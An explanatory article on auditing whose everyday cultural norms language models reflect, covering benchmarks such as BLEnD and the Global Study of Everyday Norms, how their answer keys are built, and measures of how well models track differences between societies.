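# Auditing whose everyday norms an aligned language model reflects

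## What does it mean for a model to reflect a community's everyday norms?

A large language model is a program trained on huge quantities of text to continue a piece of writing. Companies train these models further to make AI assistants, and people in many countries ask the assistants about daily life, such as what to wear to a wedding, how much to tip, or how to tell a colleague that a plan has mistakes. The right answer often depends on where the person lives. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people want, so they have to ask which people. Auditing everyday norms is one way to find out whose expectations an assistant's answers fit.

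An everyday norm is a community's shared expectation about what people ordinarily do, or may acceptably do, in a common situation. For example, two imaginary towns might have different unwritten norms about when guests should arrive for dinner at eight. In Northtown, guests arrive within a few minutes of eight, and anyone later apologises. In Southtown, people arrive closer to nine, and the host won't be ready for a guest who comes at eight.

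*Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) lists several aspects of such norms: what people regularly do, what they expect others to do, sanctions for those who deviate, and ideas about how one should behave. In Southtown, all of these point to nine o'clock, but they could differ. If most guests came at nine but thought half past eight would be politer, "When do guests arrive?" and "When should guests arrive?" would have different correct answers, and whoever wrote the test would have to choose which question to ask.

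Cultural commonsense, a related idea, is knowledge of daily life that most members of a community take for granted and outsiders may lack. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that wedding dresses are typically red, which is common knowledge in China, India and Vietnam but not in Italy or France. Cultural commonsense includes both norms, such as bringing a gift when visiting, and plain facts, such as which side of the car the driver sits on.

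Everyday norms are different from broad values and political opinions. Someone who knew exactly how religious Southtown is would still not know when to ring the bell. But values are related to everyday norms. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked people in 90 societies to rate ordinary acts, such as laughing, eating or flirting, in situations such as a funeral or a bus ride. They separately measured belief in God and views on abortion, homosexuality and divorce. Societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive in general, especially towards behaviour that people find vulgar, but less permissive towards behaviour that bothers others in a particular setting. Because the same value can go with looser norms for some behaviour and stricter norms for other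 behaviour, a model that had learned only the value would get some of the norms wrong.

Everyday norms also differ from opinions in that people within a society mostly agree on what is appropriate in a familiar situation, whereas neighbours can disagree about abortion all their lives. A statement about when guests arrive in Southtown can therefore be more or less correct, even though some households there will always eat at eight.

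### Knowledge, default and endorsement

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "When do guests in Southtown arrive for an eight o'clock dinner?" This works like a named-country prompt, but with a town, and the answer is evidence of the model's knowledge. Next, the person asks, "I'm invited to dinner at eight. When should I get there?" without mentioning a place. If the assistant replies "at eight, or a few minutes after", that fits Northtown, so Northtown is its default. Then the person writes, "I live in Southtown, everyone comes at nine, and I'd rather be on time. Is that all right?" The reply shows endorsement, which is what the model recommends or approves of once it has been told the norm.

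A model can have knowledge about a community and still not use it by default. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, describe this as a split between capability and propensity. A model may be able to state the drinking age in Indonesia, but that doesn't help someone who asks in Indonesian and gets the American age.

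A model can also describe a norm accurately but endorse it more or less strongly than the community does. *Whose Norms?* compared models with human participants and found that models held to norms about symbolic gifts more firmly than people did, and treated public courtesy as binding where people allowed a choice based on comfort (*Whose Norms?*, 2026). An assistant with this habit would correctly report when Southtown dines but overstate how much people there mind. Stronger endorsement is not always better, either. If Southtown also expected female guests to wash up while the men talked, an assistant would need that information to advise a visitor well. Whether it should recommend the custom is a moral question that no survey of Southtown could settle.

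A model may also fail to use what it knows about a place even when the prompt names it. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, tested this with taboos, such as giving a green hat to a Chinese man, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. They asked yes-or-no questions about the taboos, and then disguised questions that sounded ordinary but led towards breaking one. In English, GPT-4o-mini got 76 percent of the direct questions right, yet 71 percent of its answers to the disguised ones overlooked or endorsed something offensive. The two percentages come from different sets of questions, and the disguised ones were designed to elicit mistakes. A model can therefore score well on direct questions and still lapse often, but these results don't measure how often a model ignores a taboo it knows.

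Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, tested three models on the same situations in two ways. When given the country and two options, the models picked the documented behaviour 76 to 87 percent of the time. When asked for open-ended advice, they produced it 58 to 75 percent of the time. Guessing may explain much of this difference, since random choice between two options would score 50 percent. If a model guesses blindly whenever it does not know, a score of 76 to 87 percent means it knows only about 51 to 75 percent of the norms, which is roughly the rate at which the models produced them in open-ended advice.

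In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers named the country but added a false statement about it, such as that people in Indonesia open gifts at once. The share of advice that fitted the real norm fell to between 16 and 43 percent. They then blocked the false sentence from influencing the rest of the computation in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. On the test set for this experiment, fitting answers rose from 18 to 58 percent, about the same as when the prompt never included the sentence, so the model could have answered correctly all along.

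In ordinary use, a model can miss a norm without anyone misleading it. Suppose a visitor to Southtown asks an assistant to plan an evening with dinner at a friend's house at eight, and the assistant suggests a taxi at a quarter to eight. The question was about transport, and nothing in it prompted the assistant to consider the custom. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) makes the point that having cultural knowledge does not determine which norms apply to a request. Its example is a request for sunscreen advice, which may also raise expectations about clothing.

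### Where in training a norm could enter

Developers build an assistant in stages, and it could acquire a norm at any of them. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. If most of the writing about dinner parties in its training data comes from places like Northtown, "come at eight" will be the more likely continuation. The data may well include Southtown's custom too, in novels or travel forums, and a base model can continue a text in line with either custom, depending on the preceding words.

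Everything after this is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model on example prompts and answers so that it responds as an assistant instead of continuing the user's text. The examples can reflect their writers' habits. A few hundred example answers on etiquette from Northtown writers could teach the assistant that a helpful reply about dinner recommends arriving on time. The examples can also be almost entirely in one language. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found that UltraChat, a widely used collection of examples, was 99.9 percent English.

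In the next stage, preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Some developers first train a separate reward model on these comparisons to score any answer, then adjust the assistant towards high-scoring answers. Other methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, adjust the assistant directly from the comparisons. Both approaches extend the judges' taste to questions they never saw. If judges prefer crisp, formal answers about business meetings, the assistant's advice about dinner may change too. Three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied had learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4, so any norms reflected in those preferences could have passed to them.

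Suppose the finished assistant's answer is "arrive at eight sharp". The base model may already have favored that answer, or it may have been evenly balanced until the example answers or the raters shifted it. Post-training may also have added no new information about dinners and only changed which of two customs, both already learned, the model gives first. All of these histories produce the same answer, so questioning the finished assistant cannot show which one occurred.

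Comparing saved versions of one model from before and after each training stage can help show what each stage changed. Ryan and colleagues chose their models with this in mind, although Meta had not released the middle version of Llama 2 Chat. Mor-Lan and colleagues found a stronger lean towards American answers in tuned models than in their base versions, but comparing only the base and finished versions cannot separate the effect of training on example answers from the effect of training on preferences.

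### Language as a second explanation

Language coverage means which languages a model has learned and how well, and also which languages a benchmark includes. Suppose an auditor asks about each town in its own language, and the model has read a lot of Northtown's language but very little of Southtown's. If the Southtown answers are worse, the model may know little about Southtown's dinners, or it may have misunderstood the questions. Language is then a confound, a second factor that varies along with the one under study, so the auditor can't attribute the difference to either alone. Asking every question in English removes the difference in language but can hide knowledge that the model reaches more easily in the local language. Across 13 locales and roughly 80 models, *The Masked Advantage* (2026) found that worse scores in a local language often came from weak command of the language rather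 than missing cultural knowledge.

### From opinion polls to daily life

The question "whose?" first took measurable form in 2023, and it concerned opinions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and put them to nine models. For each question they read off the probability a model gave to each answer and compared this spread with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. Their score for one question is

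1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of answer options and W is the least amount of probability, multiplied by the number of steps it has to travel along the ordered options, that turns one spread into the other. If every person chose the first of four options and a model put all its weight on the second, W would be 1 and the score about 0.67. All its weight on the fourth would give W = 3 and a score of 0.

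By this measure, each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the models was. Base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's feedback-tuned models were closest to liberal, educated and well-off people. That matched what OpenAI had published about its raters, but Santurkar and colleagues did not conclude that the raters were the cause, because the commercial models' data were not public. They also warned against treating the score as a target, since matching a group more closely could mean matching its racist views more closely.

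Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries, using 2,556 questions from international surveys and a model built by Anthropic. They asked each question as written, then with a country named, then in translation. When the questions were asked as written, the model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the questions were asked in Russian, the answers were not closest to Russian opinion. Naming Russia moved the answers towards Russian opinion, but sometimes far past it. For example, the model rated sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74 percent of the time, compared with about 31 percent of Russians.

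In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs and values, and compared its answers with those from 65 nations. GPT's answers tended to be less similar to those from nations more culturally distant from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations that had a distance score.

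These studies differ on where the lean came from. Atari and colleagues thought the training text was the most likely source. Durmus and colleagues pointed to both the mostly English text and the mostly North American feedback, but when they varied the amount of preference training, they saw no strong change in whose opinions the answers resembled. That result fits poorly with the shift that Santurkar and colleagues saw between base and tuned models, though the two teams tested different models on different questions.

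Opinion surveys also covered almost nothing of daily life. Separate tests of daily life began slightly earlier. GeoMLAMA, a 2022 dataset, contains questions whose answers differ by country, such as which units people measure in, and in 2024 Shen and colleagues used it to compare models' knowledge of five countries. BLEnD, a collection of questions about everyday habits in 16 countries and regions, followed the same year. Unlike a poll question about abortion, these questions have answers that a model can get wrong. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) argue that everyday norms need their own test because the pattern of differences between societies can change from one behaviour to the next. They gave four models the 150 scenarios that people in 90 societies had already rated, once for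 each named society and once with no society named. This let them use the same human ratings to check both a model's knowledge of those societies and its assumptions when no society is named.

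## How is a community's common sense turned into a test?

To mark an assistant's answers about daily life, an auditor needs an answer key. Reference books don't list norms such as when guests arrive in Southtown, so the key has to come from people who live there. Researchers have collected such keys in two main ways. For BLEnD, they asked local people what others around them usually do. For the Global Study of Everyday Norms, they asked how acceptable an act would be. The results also depend on smaller decisions, such as how many people to ask and how to handle disagreement among them.

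### Building BLEnD

Much cultural commonsense never gets written down. In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) therefore had people write a test by hand for 16 countries and regions and 13 languages, from English and Spanish to Assamese and Hausa. In each place, at least two native speakers wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics: food, sport, family, education, holidays and leisure, and working life. The instructions ruled out yes-or-no questions, so writers had to ask what time people leave work rather than whether they leave at half past five. They also ruled out questions that invite a stereotype, such as who looks after the children at home.

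The team then removed duplicates and any question that made sense in only one place, and kept 500. Each question has a gap for the name of a country or region, so every place gets the same questions with its own name filled in. This makes places comparable but leaves out questions about customs specific to one place. For example, Bihu, the festival at which Assamese families gather, can appear as an answer to a general question about holidays, but the test has no questions about how to behave at it. Native speakers translated the questions for 14 of the places, so those places have them in both English and a local language. The United States and the United Kingdom have them only in English, for a total of 15,000 short-answer items.

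Next, five local people answered each question, without search engines or chatbots. They had to be native speakers from the place who had lived there for more than half their lives, a condition the team could not fully meet for North Korea. Each person gave one short answer, or up to three if one was not enough. They could also say that they didn't know or that the question didn't apply to their culture. When someone didn't know, the team asked another person, and gave up on a question only after more than five people had failed to answer.

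One or two people from each place then cleaned the replies. They removed answers that came from misreading the question, merged different wordings of the same answer, such as "go to bed" and "sleep", and translated everything into English. This produced a list of answers with a vote count for each. When asked on which holiday all family members reunite, all five British annotators named Christmas, and all five South Koreans named both the Lunar New Year and Chuseok, the autumn harvest festival. In the United States, Thanksgiving got four votes and Christmas two.

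Merging answers can change which one wins. Suppose five annotators name a common snack, and two say mango, one says papaya and two say crisps. If the reviewer merges mango and papaya as "fruit", fruit wins by three to two. Otherwise, mango and crisps tie. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD to 33 pairs of language and culture for a public competition. They told reviewers to keep a general term such as "fruit" separate from a specific one such as "mango".

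### Two ways to mark an answer

The short-answer form is scored generously. A model's reply counts as correct if it contains any answer on the local list, even one that only one person gave. The British list for popular street food, for example, has two votes each for kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips, and a model gets full marks for naming any of them. Software first reduces words to their basic forms, so that "apples" matches "apple". A place's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over two prompts: one only asks the question, and the other tells the model to answer as a person from that place.

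The multiple-choice form is stricter and exists only in English. The correct answer is the one with the most local votes. For the three wrong options, Myung and colleagues took answers to the same question that had at least two votes in other places, and used GPT-4 to discard any that resembled a local answer. No two wrong options could come from the same place. A question about street food in Mexico might offer tacos alongside hot dogs from the United States, doner kebab from Azerbaijan and stir-fried rice cakes from South Korea. When other places supplied too few wrong answers, GPT-4 made up the rest. The options appear in alphabetical order.

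One question can produce many items because the team used every combination of three wrong options. A question with six wrong answers available has 20 versions. The 37,557 multiple-choice items are therefore far from independent, and the mix of topics differs between places. Holidays and leisure account for 2,135 of the 3,699 items about Iran but 500 of the 1,942 about the United States, so a difference between the two countries' overall scores may partly reflect the difference in topics. Averaging over the versions of each question first, so that every question counts once, would remove most of this problem.

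### A survey of what is acceptable

The Global Study of Everyday Norms began as research on people, not language models. Eriksson and colleagues combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios. The behaviours were arguing, laughing, cursing, kissing, crying, singing, talking, flirting, listening to headphones, reading a newspaper, bargaining, eating, resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. The situations were a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a park, a city pavement, a bus, a cinema and a party. In their earlier American study, Eriksson and colleagues had defined an everyday behaviour as a conscious act that some people do regularly, that most people could do, and that is possible almost anywhere. Such acts can be combined with any situation, and researchers can ask about the same combinations in both Sweden and Ethiopia.

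Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 participants in 90 societies took the survey, using one of 41 translated questionnaires. To limit fatigue, each participant rated only a random selection of scenarios, on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. The scale has no neutral option, so participants had to lean one way or the other. The researchers coded the ratings from −2.5 to +2.5 and used each scenario's average rating in a society as the measure of that society's norm. The median number of ratings per average is 54, but a few averages are based on very few ratings, and one on a single person's.

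The grid of 90 societies and 150 scenarios has 13,500 cells, and only 32 are empty. Most of the gaps come from local ethics rules, which kept kissing out of the Saudi questionnaire and both kissing and flirting out of the Kuwaiti one. Societies might be expected to differ on these behaviours, so the gaps matter even though there are few of them.

Societies mostly ranked the scenarios in a similar order, and the differences between societies were small by comparison. A model that had learned only what people nearly everywhere think, for instance that laughing suits a party better than a funeral, could therefore come close to the ratings of almost any society. To test whether it knows about one society in particular, an auditor has to hold the scenario fixed and check whether the model's estimates rise and fall across societies as the survey's averages do.

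### What people do and what they accept

Most BLEnD questions are about what people do, while the survey's ratings are about what people find acceptable. The two usually go together. Eriksson and colleagues also asked some participants how common each of the 150 scenarios was, and the worldwide averages for commonness and appropriateness had a correlation of 0.84. Squaring this shows that commonness accounts for about 71 percent of the variation in appropriateness, so there can still be many exceptions. For example, most guests in a town might come at nine but think half past eight would be more polite.

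An auditor can mark a BLEnD answer right or wrong, and can often trace a wrong one to the place where it would have been right. When the key is an average rating, the auditor can measure how far off the model is, so missing by 0.2 points counts for less than missing by 2. But the auditor can't trace a single rating from the model to a place, because many societies may share the same average. The auditor would have to compare the model's ratings across many scenarios to see which society they resemble.

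NormAd, a benchmark by Rao and colleagues (2025), is also about acceptability. According to Eriksson and colleagues, models judge whether behaviour is socially acceptable in etiquette situations from 75 countries. Because the situations come from the countries' own etiquette, they can include customs that a fixed list of 15 behaviours would miss. Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *CulturALL* that NormAd is mostly in English and mainly about social interaction.

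CulturALL was built to cover more of daily life, such as planning a trip or buying something online. It has 2,610 items in 14 languages about 51 regions. Each item sets a scene and then asks a question with an objective answer. The items leave out explicit hints, so a model often has to work out the place from vocabulary or institutions. A wrong answer can therefore come from misreading the clues, missing knowledge or poor reasoning, and the score alone does not show which. The team also tried to make an item harder if at least two of three test models had solved it, and dropped items that every tested setup got right. The scores therefore show how models compare on difficult items, but understate how often a model would be right in ordinary use.

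### What a wrong answer can reveal

Accuracy shows which communities a model knows less well, but not what the model puts in place of the missing knowledge. BLEnD's multiple-choice form can help with this, because most wrong options are answers given by people in other places. An auditor can count how often a model's errors match each place's answers. The raw count is misleading, however, because some places' answers appear as options more often than others'.

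Suppose a model takes a test of this kind about Southtown and gets 80 questions wrong. Each of those questions had three wrong options, for a total of 240. Northtown, Eastport and Westbridge supplied 72 each. Hillford supplied only 24, because its customs are so close to Southtown's that its answers often matched the correct one and the test's makers had to leave them out. If the model had picked at random among the wrong options, it would have chosen each town's answer a third of the times it appeared.

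| Town | Times on offer | Times chosen | Expected from random picking | Chosen divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 72 | 36 | 24 | 1.5 |
| Eastport | 72 | 18 | 24 | 0.75 |
| Westbridge | 72 | 14 | 24 | 0.58 |
| Hillford | 24 | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |

Hillford has the fewest choices by raw count, but after the correction, the model favors Hillford's answers as much as Northtown's. The evidence that it favors Northtown's is much stronger, because random picking would give Northtown 36 or more choices less than one time in 200, but would give Hillford 12 or more about one time in 15.

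Several features of BLEnD complicate the count. When a question has 20 versions, each wrong option appears in 10 of them, so one mistaken idea can show up as 10 errors. GPT-4 made up some of the options, and these need their own category because they belong to no place. Places also share answers. For example, all five annotators for Azerbaijan named the spring festival Novruz as the holiday when families reunite. If a model picked Christmas instead, its answer would match the top answer in the United Kingdom, Spain and Mexico. The auditor could split the credit among all the places that gave the answer, or count only answers that a single place gave.

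Short answers can instead be sorted by hand, as Myung and colleagues did with GPT-4's wrong answers. One category was answers from another country's point of view. For North Korea, most of these reflected South Korea. For Azerbaijan, many reflected other countries in the Caucasus, and GPT-4 sometimes replied in Turkish. So the norms that replace a community's own can come from a neighbour or a related language, and an auditor who looked only for American answers would miss them. For Ethiopia, 48 percent of the wrong answers were stereotypical. For West Java, GPT-4 often answered questions about food with seblak, a famous local dish, whatever the question was. A count of which country each answer reflects would not capture these errors, because they involve the right place.

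All these questions name the country, so the direction of a model's errors is evidence about what fills gaps in its knowledge, not about which norms it applies when no country is named.

### Countries standing for cultures

A test that marks answers by country treats each country as if it had one culture. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, reviewed the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers on language technology and culture. Researchers used nationality as a proxy for culture in 36 percent of the papers, and in 28 percent they acknowledged that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within a group. Zhou and colleagues argue that the problem is more than a shortage of data. Drawing on sociolinguistics, they describe culture as something people continually create in their dealings with each other, at many levels from the nation down to a single conversation.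 One person can belong to several groups at once, and more detailed country categories would not capture this.

BLEnD uses some units smaller than countries, treating West Java separately from Indonesia and including Assam and Northern Nigeria instead of India and Nigeria as a whole. The 2026 extension has separate sets for English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil in Singapore. Ousidhoum and colleagues still concede that they kept to such borders because finer divisions would have been hard to annotate at scale.

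Zhou and colleagues propose starting from a particular product and its users. They suggest that for a health chatbot, people's familiarity with medical terms may matter more than their nationality. This makes sense for a developer with one product, but it helps less with a general assistant, where the country is often the only information available about where someone lives. Country averages are still useful in that case, as long as nobody takes them to describe everyone in the country.

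Zhou and colleagues also warn that statements about a group collected from the internet are closer to stereotypes, because they mostly record what the writers found worth remarking on. Customs that nobody discusses never appear. This warning applies to part of CulturALL. Lin and colleagues searched Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, in Chinese for posts about each country or region, and had GPT-4o draft items from the results. Posts about another country may well reflect what surprised Chinese visitors. The team's 15 annotators checked the samples and rejected 17 percent, but the annotators for Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese were Chinese nationals who had studied the language. BLEnD is less exposed to the problem because locals answered from their own experience, although locals can also repeat stereotypes about their country.

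### Who gets counted

In BLEnD, the most popular answer to a question got 3.16 votes out of five on average, so often two of the five local people did not give the answer that the multiple-choice form treats as correct. For the family holiday, two Ethiopian annotators named Easter and one named Ramadan. If Easter becomes the correct answer, the key leaves out Muslim families, although the filter stops the test from offering Ramadan as a wrong option. The short-answer form accepts both. A compromise would be to give each answer credit in proportion to its votes, which BLEnD's published counts make possible.

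Averages can hide disagreement too. If half a society rates eating on the bus +1.5 and the other half −1.5, the average is zero. It is also zero if everyone is nearly indifferent, with half at +0.5 and half at −0.5. A model that answered "zero" would match both averages, but a traveller who ate on the bus would be more likely to annoy someone in the first society.

Five annotators are also too few to judge divided norms reliably, though they are enough for norms that nearly everyone shares. Suppose 60 percent of a town would give one answer and 40 percent another. The chance that most of a random five give the less popular answer is 32 percent. If the split is 80 to 20, the chance falls to 6 percent.

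In each of eight of BLEnD's 16 places, the same five people answered every question, and they were not a random sample. All five in Ethiopia were men, and four of them had a master's degree. All five in Assam were women. Everyone in Azerbaijan and West Java was under 30. For the other eight places, the team recruited more people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, including 87 in the United States and 119 in the United Kingdom. These recruits were not always typical either. Only one of the 59 Chinese annotators had spent their whole life in China, and more than half had a master's degree or a doctorate.

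This can distort comparisons between countries, because the quality of the answer key varies by country. The American lists average 4.38 different answers per question and the Ethiopian lists 2.55. Ethiopians didn't agree with each other more than Americans did, so their shorter lists probably reflect fewer annotators and fewer answers from each. Having few annotators doesn't always lead to short lists, since Assam's five produced the longest of all. But because any listed answer counts as correct, a model that knew the United States and Ethiopia equally well would tend to score higher on the United States. An auditor who finds a gap between countries on the short-answer form should therefore check whether it remains on the multiple-choice form, where each item has only one correct answer.

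The Global Study of Everyday Norms has many more respondents per society, but on average 70 percent of a society's respondents were students. The study recruited participants through emails, social media and survey companies. To check the sample, Eriksson and colleagues compared three values measured in the same survey with results from nationally representative surveys. Across societies, the correlation was 0.73 for views on personal choices such as divorce, 0.74 for views on gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God. They also found that averages based only on students had a correlation of 0.98 with averages based on everyone.

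The comparison with representative surveys is better evidence than the comparison of students' averages with those of the full sample. Students make up most of that sample, so the two sets of averages would be similar even if non-students disagreed with students. Comparing students with non-students directly is also more informative, and Eriksson and colleagues found only negligible differences between them on a measure of moral priorities. But both of these stronger checks concern values, and no nationally representative survey of everyday norms was available for comparison. Older or less educated people could still differ from students about norms such as phone use at a funeral.

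A good answer key also goes out of date. In 12 percent of the papers that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, the researchers acknowledged that their data were a snapshot of something that changes. Twelve of the survey's behaviours also appeared in a study from about 20 years earlier, which gives an idea of how fast ratings change. Across the 22 societies compared, the average rating for crying rose by 0.56 points, with an increase in every society, while the rating for flirting fell by 0.34 points. An auditor using the old ratings would now mark some correct answers wrong.

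Finally, developers may train models on a published answer key. BLEnD has been public since 2024, and Ousidhoum and colleagues found that some competition entries scored perfectly on its older Chinese questions. They thought it plausible that some models had been trained on the benchmark, so they based their main results on newly collected questions.

### How much answers depend on the form of the question

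Even with a perfect answer key, a model's score depends on the question format. In the same competition, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly answered 43 percent of the English short-answer questions about Morocco and 85 percent of the multiple-choice ones. Guessing among four options whenever it didn't know the answer would raise its score from 43 percent to only about 58, so guessing explains only part of the difference.

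Part of the remaining gap may come from recognition, since a model can pick out an answer it would not have produced, or rule out options that clearly belong elsewhere. The multiple-choice form also leaves out questions with no typical answer. The short-answer scorer makes mistakes because it only matches words. When one team had people check a system's Persian answers, they rated it 18 percentage points higher than the automatic scorer had. An auditor should therefore be wary of claims that a model "knows" a given percentage of a country's norms. Comparisons between countries are more reliable. Myung and colleagues found that countries with higher scores on one form tended to score higher on the other, with an average correlation of 0.93.

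The order of the options also matters, and one competition team reported that its system was sensitive to it. This is a particular problem when counting errors by country, because BLEnD lists options alphabetically, so "tacos" will usually be near the end and "barbecue" near the beginning. If a model tended to pick the last option when unsure, it would appear to lean towards places whose answers start with letters late in the alphabet. Asking each question several times with the options shuffled would show whether this is happening.

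Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. When Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate the survey's ratings, one version of the prompt said "university students" instead of "people". For the average scenario, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.73 across societies, although the real averages for students and for the whole sample were almost the same. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between repeated answers. Broader patterns were more stable. When the question was reworded, and again when the scale ran from 0 to 100, all four models they tested still made societies look more alike than the survey did. A pattern that holds across such changes deserves much more trust than a single estimate for one society.

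Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind the use of surveys to evaluate models' cultural alignment: that the results reflect the model and not the design of the evaluation, that a model which matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They concluded that survey-based evaluation has significant limitations and needs systematic robustness checks.

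Tests of everyday norms rely on the same assumptions to different degrees. BLEnD's short-answer scores depend partly on prompting, since half of each score comes from a prompt that tells the model to answer as a local person. An auditor can measure this effect by reporting the scores for the two prompts separately. Generalising from a few topics is harder to justify. Models did worse on BLEnD's questions about food and holidays than on those about work and education, so even within one benchmark, a good score on work questions is weak evidence that a model knows a community's food or holiday customs.

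## How well do models know which norms hold where?

Early tests checked facts one country at a time. In 2024, Shen and colleagues asked eight models questions from GeoMLAMA, such as what colour wedding dresses usually are. Each prompt named a country and listed the possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 percent. In English, GPT-4 got between 81 and 85 percent right for the United States, China and India, but only 53 percent for Kenya and 44 percent for Iran.

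Models usually scored lower when asked in the local language. GPT-4 improved on China in Chinese and on Iran in Farsi, but it dropped from 81 to 70 percent on India in Hindi and from 53 to 45 percent on Kenya in Swahili. Falcon-40B, an open model, scored 42 percent on Iran in English and zero in Farsi. It could not follow the instructions in Farsi, so the zero does not show what it had learned about Iran.

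Questions with one right answer also can't show whether a model knows how much two societies' norms differ. People in both may disapprove of shouting on a bus, but mildly in one and strongly in the other. To test this, an auditor needs graded ratings of the same behaviour from many places, which the Global Study of Everyday Norms provides.

### Four models, 90 societies

In their 2026 test of models, Eriksson and colleagues used the same prompt template for every society and scenario. They asked the model to imagine that people from the named society had rated how appropriate the behaviour was, and to estimate the average rating to two decimal places, without comment. The prompt included the survey's scale from −2.5 to +2.5, with both ends described in words. The team sent each prompt five times and averaged the valid replies, so a full round with one model took 67,340 calls.

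The team first tested GPT-5, after registering the data collection in September 2025 without hypotheses. GPT-5 understated the differences between societies, and it tracked those differences better for behaviour that people find vulgar. In April 2026 the team registered both patterns as predictions before querying GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both predictions held in all three models. The rest of the study is exploratory, so it deserves somewhat less trust.

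The data collection had some faults. When the team wrote its predictions, a parsing error had dropped most of GPT-5's stored ratings, but the raw replies survived, and neither prediction depended on a GPT-5 figure. The prompt template also lacked a space before the scenario, and restoring it for 26 societies and 120 scenarios changed little. A more serious problem for ranking the models is that GPT-5 and Gemini produced hidden reasoning before every answer, while GPT-5.4 produced none. All four models are also older now, and the team used GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 to review its drafts.

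### The size of differences and their pattern

Eriksson and colleagues measured the size of the differences and their pattern separately. For one scenario,

compression = SD of the model's estimates across societies / SD of the survey means across societies,

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A value of 1 means the model spreads societies as widely as the survey does, and a value below 1 means it understates the differences. For the pattern, they used the ordinary correlation coefficient across societies:

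cross-cultural correlation = Σ(mᵢ − m̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √[Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²].

Here mᵢ is the model's estimate for society i, hᵢ is the survey mean there, and m̄ and h̄ are the averages over all societies. The correlation is high when the model gives higher ratings to the societies that are more accepting. The team calculated both figures for each scenario and averaged them over the 150 scenarios.

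Suppose a survey asks four towns about eating on the bus, and two models estimate the results.

| Town | Survey mean | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Southtown | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Eastport | −0.5 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Westbridge | −1.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The squared deviations from the average add up to 5.0 for the survey and 0.68 for Model A, so Model A's compression is √(0.68 / 5.0), or about 0.37. Its correlation is 1.6 / √(0.68 × 5.0), or about 0.87. Model A mostly identifies which towns are relaxed about eating on the bus, but it puts Northtown and Westbridge 0.8 points apart when the real gap is 3. Model B has a compression of exactly 1 and a correlation of 0, so it spreads the towns as widely as the survey does, but its differences between towns don't track the survey's.

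The four real models did badly on both measures.

| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural correlation | Correlation within a society | Respondents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

The correlation within a society is between the model's estimates and the survey means across the 150 scenarios, averaged over the 90 societies. "Respondents beaten" is the average share of a society's respondents whose own ratings were further from that society's averages than the model's estimates were.

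Noise accounts for some of the weakness in the cross-cultural correlations. The survey means come from limited numbers of people, so even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only about 0.90 with them. The models' answers also varied from one call to the next. Correcting for both raises the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40, and removing sampling noise from the survey's spread raises compression to between 0.47 and 0.54. Noise explains very little of Claude's result, because its repeated answers ranked the societies in nearly the same order each time and that order correlated only weakly with the survey's.

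The models also had trouble judging how norms had changed over time. The team asked them to rate 120 scenarios in 26 societies, both for the present and for twenty years earlier, and compared the differences with the changes between an older survey and the new one. Answering "more permissive" every time would have given the right direction of change for 56 percent of scenarios. Gemini was right for 65 percent, and the other three models for 46 to 52 percent.

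### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

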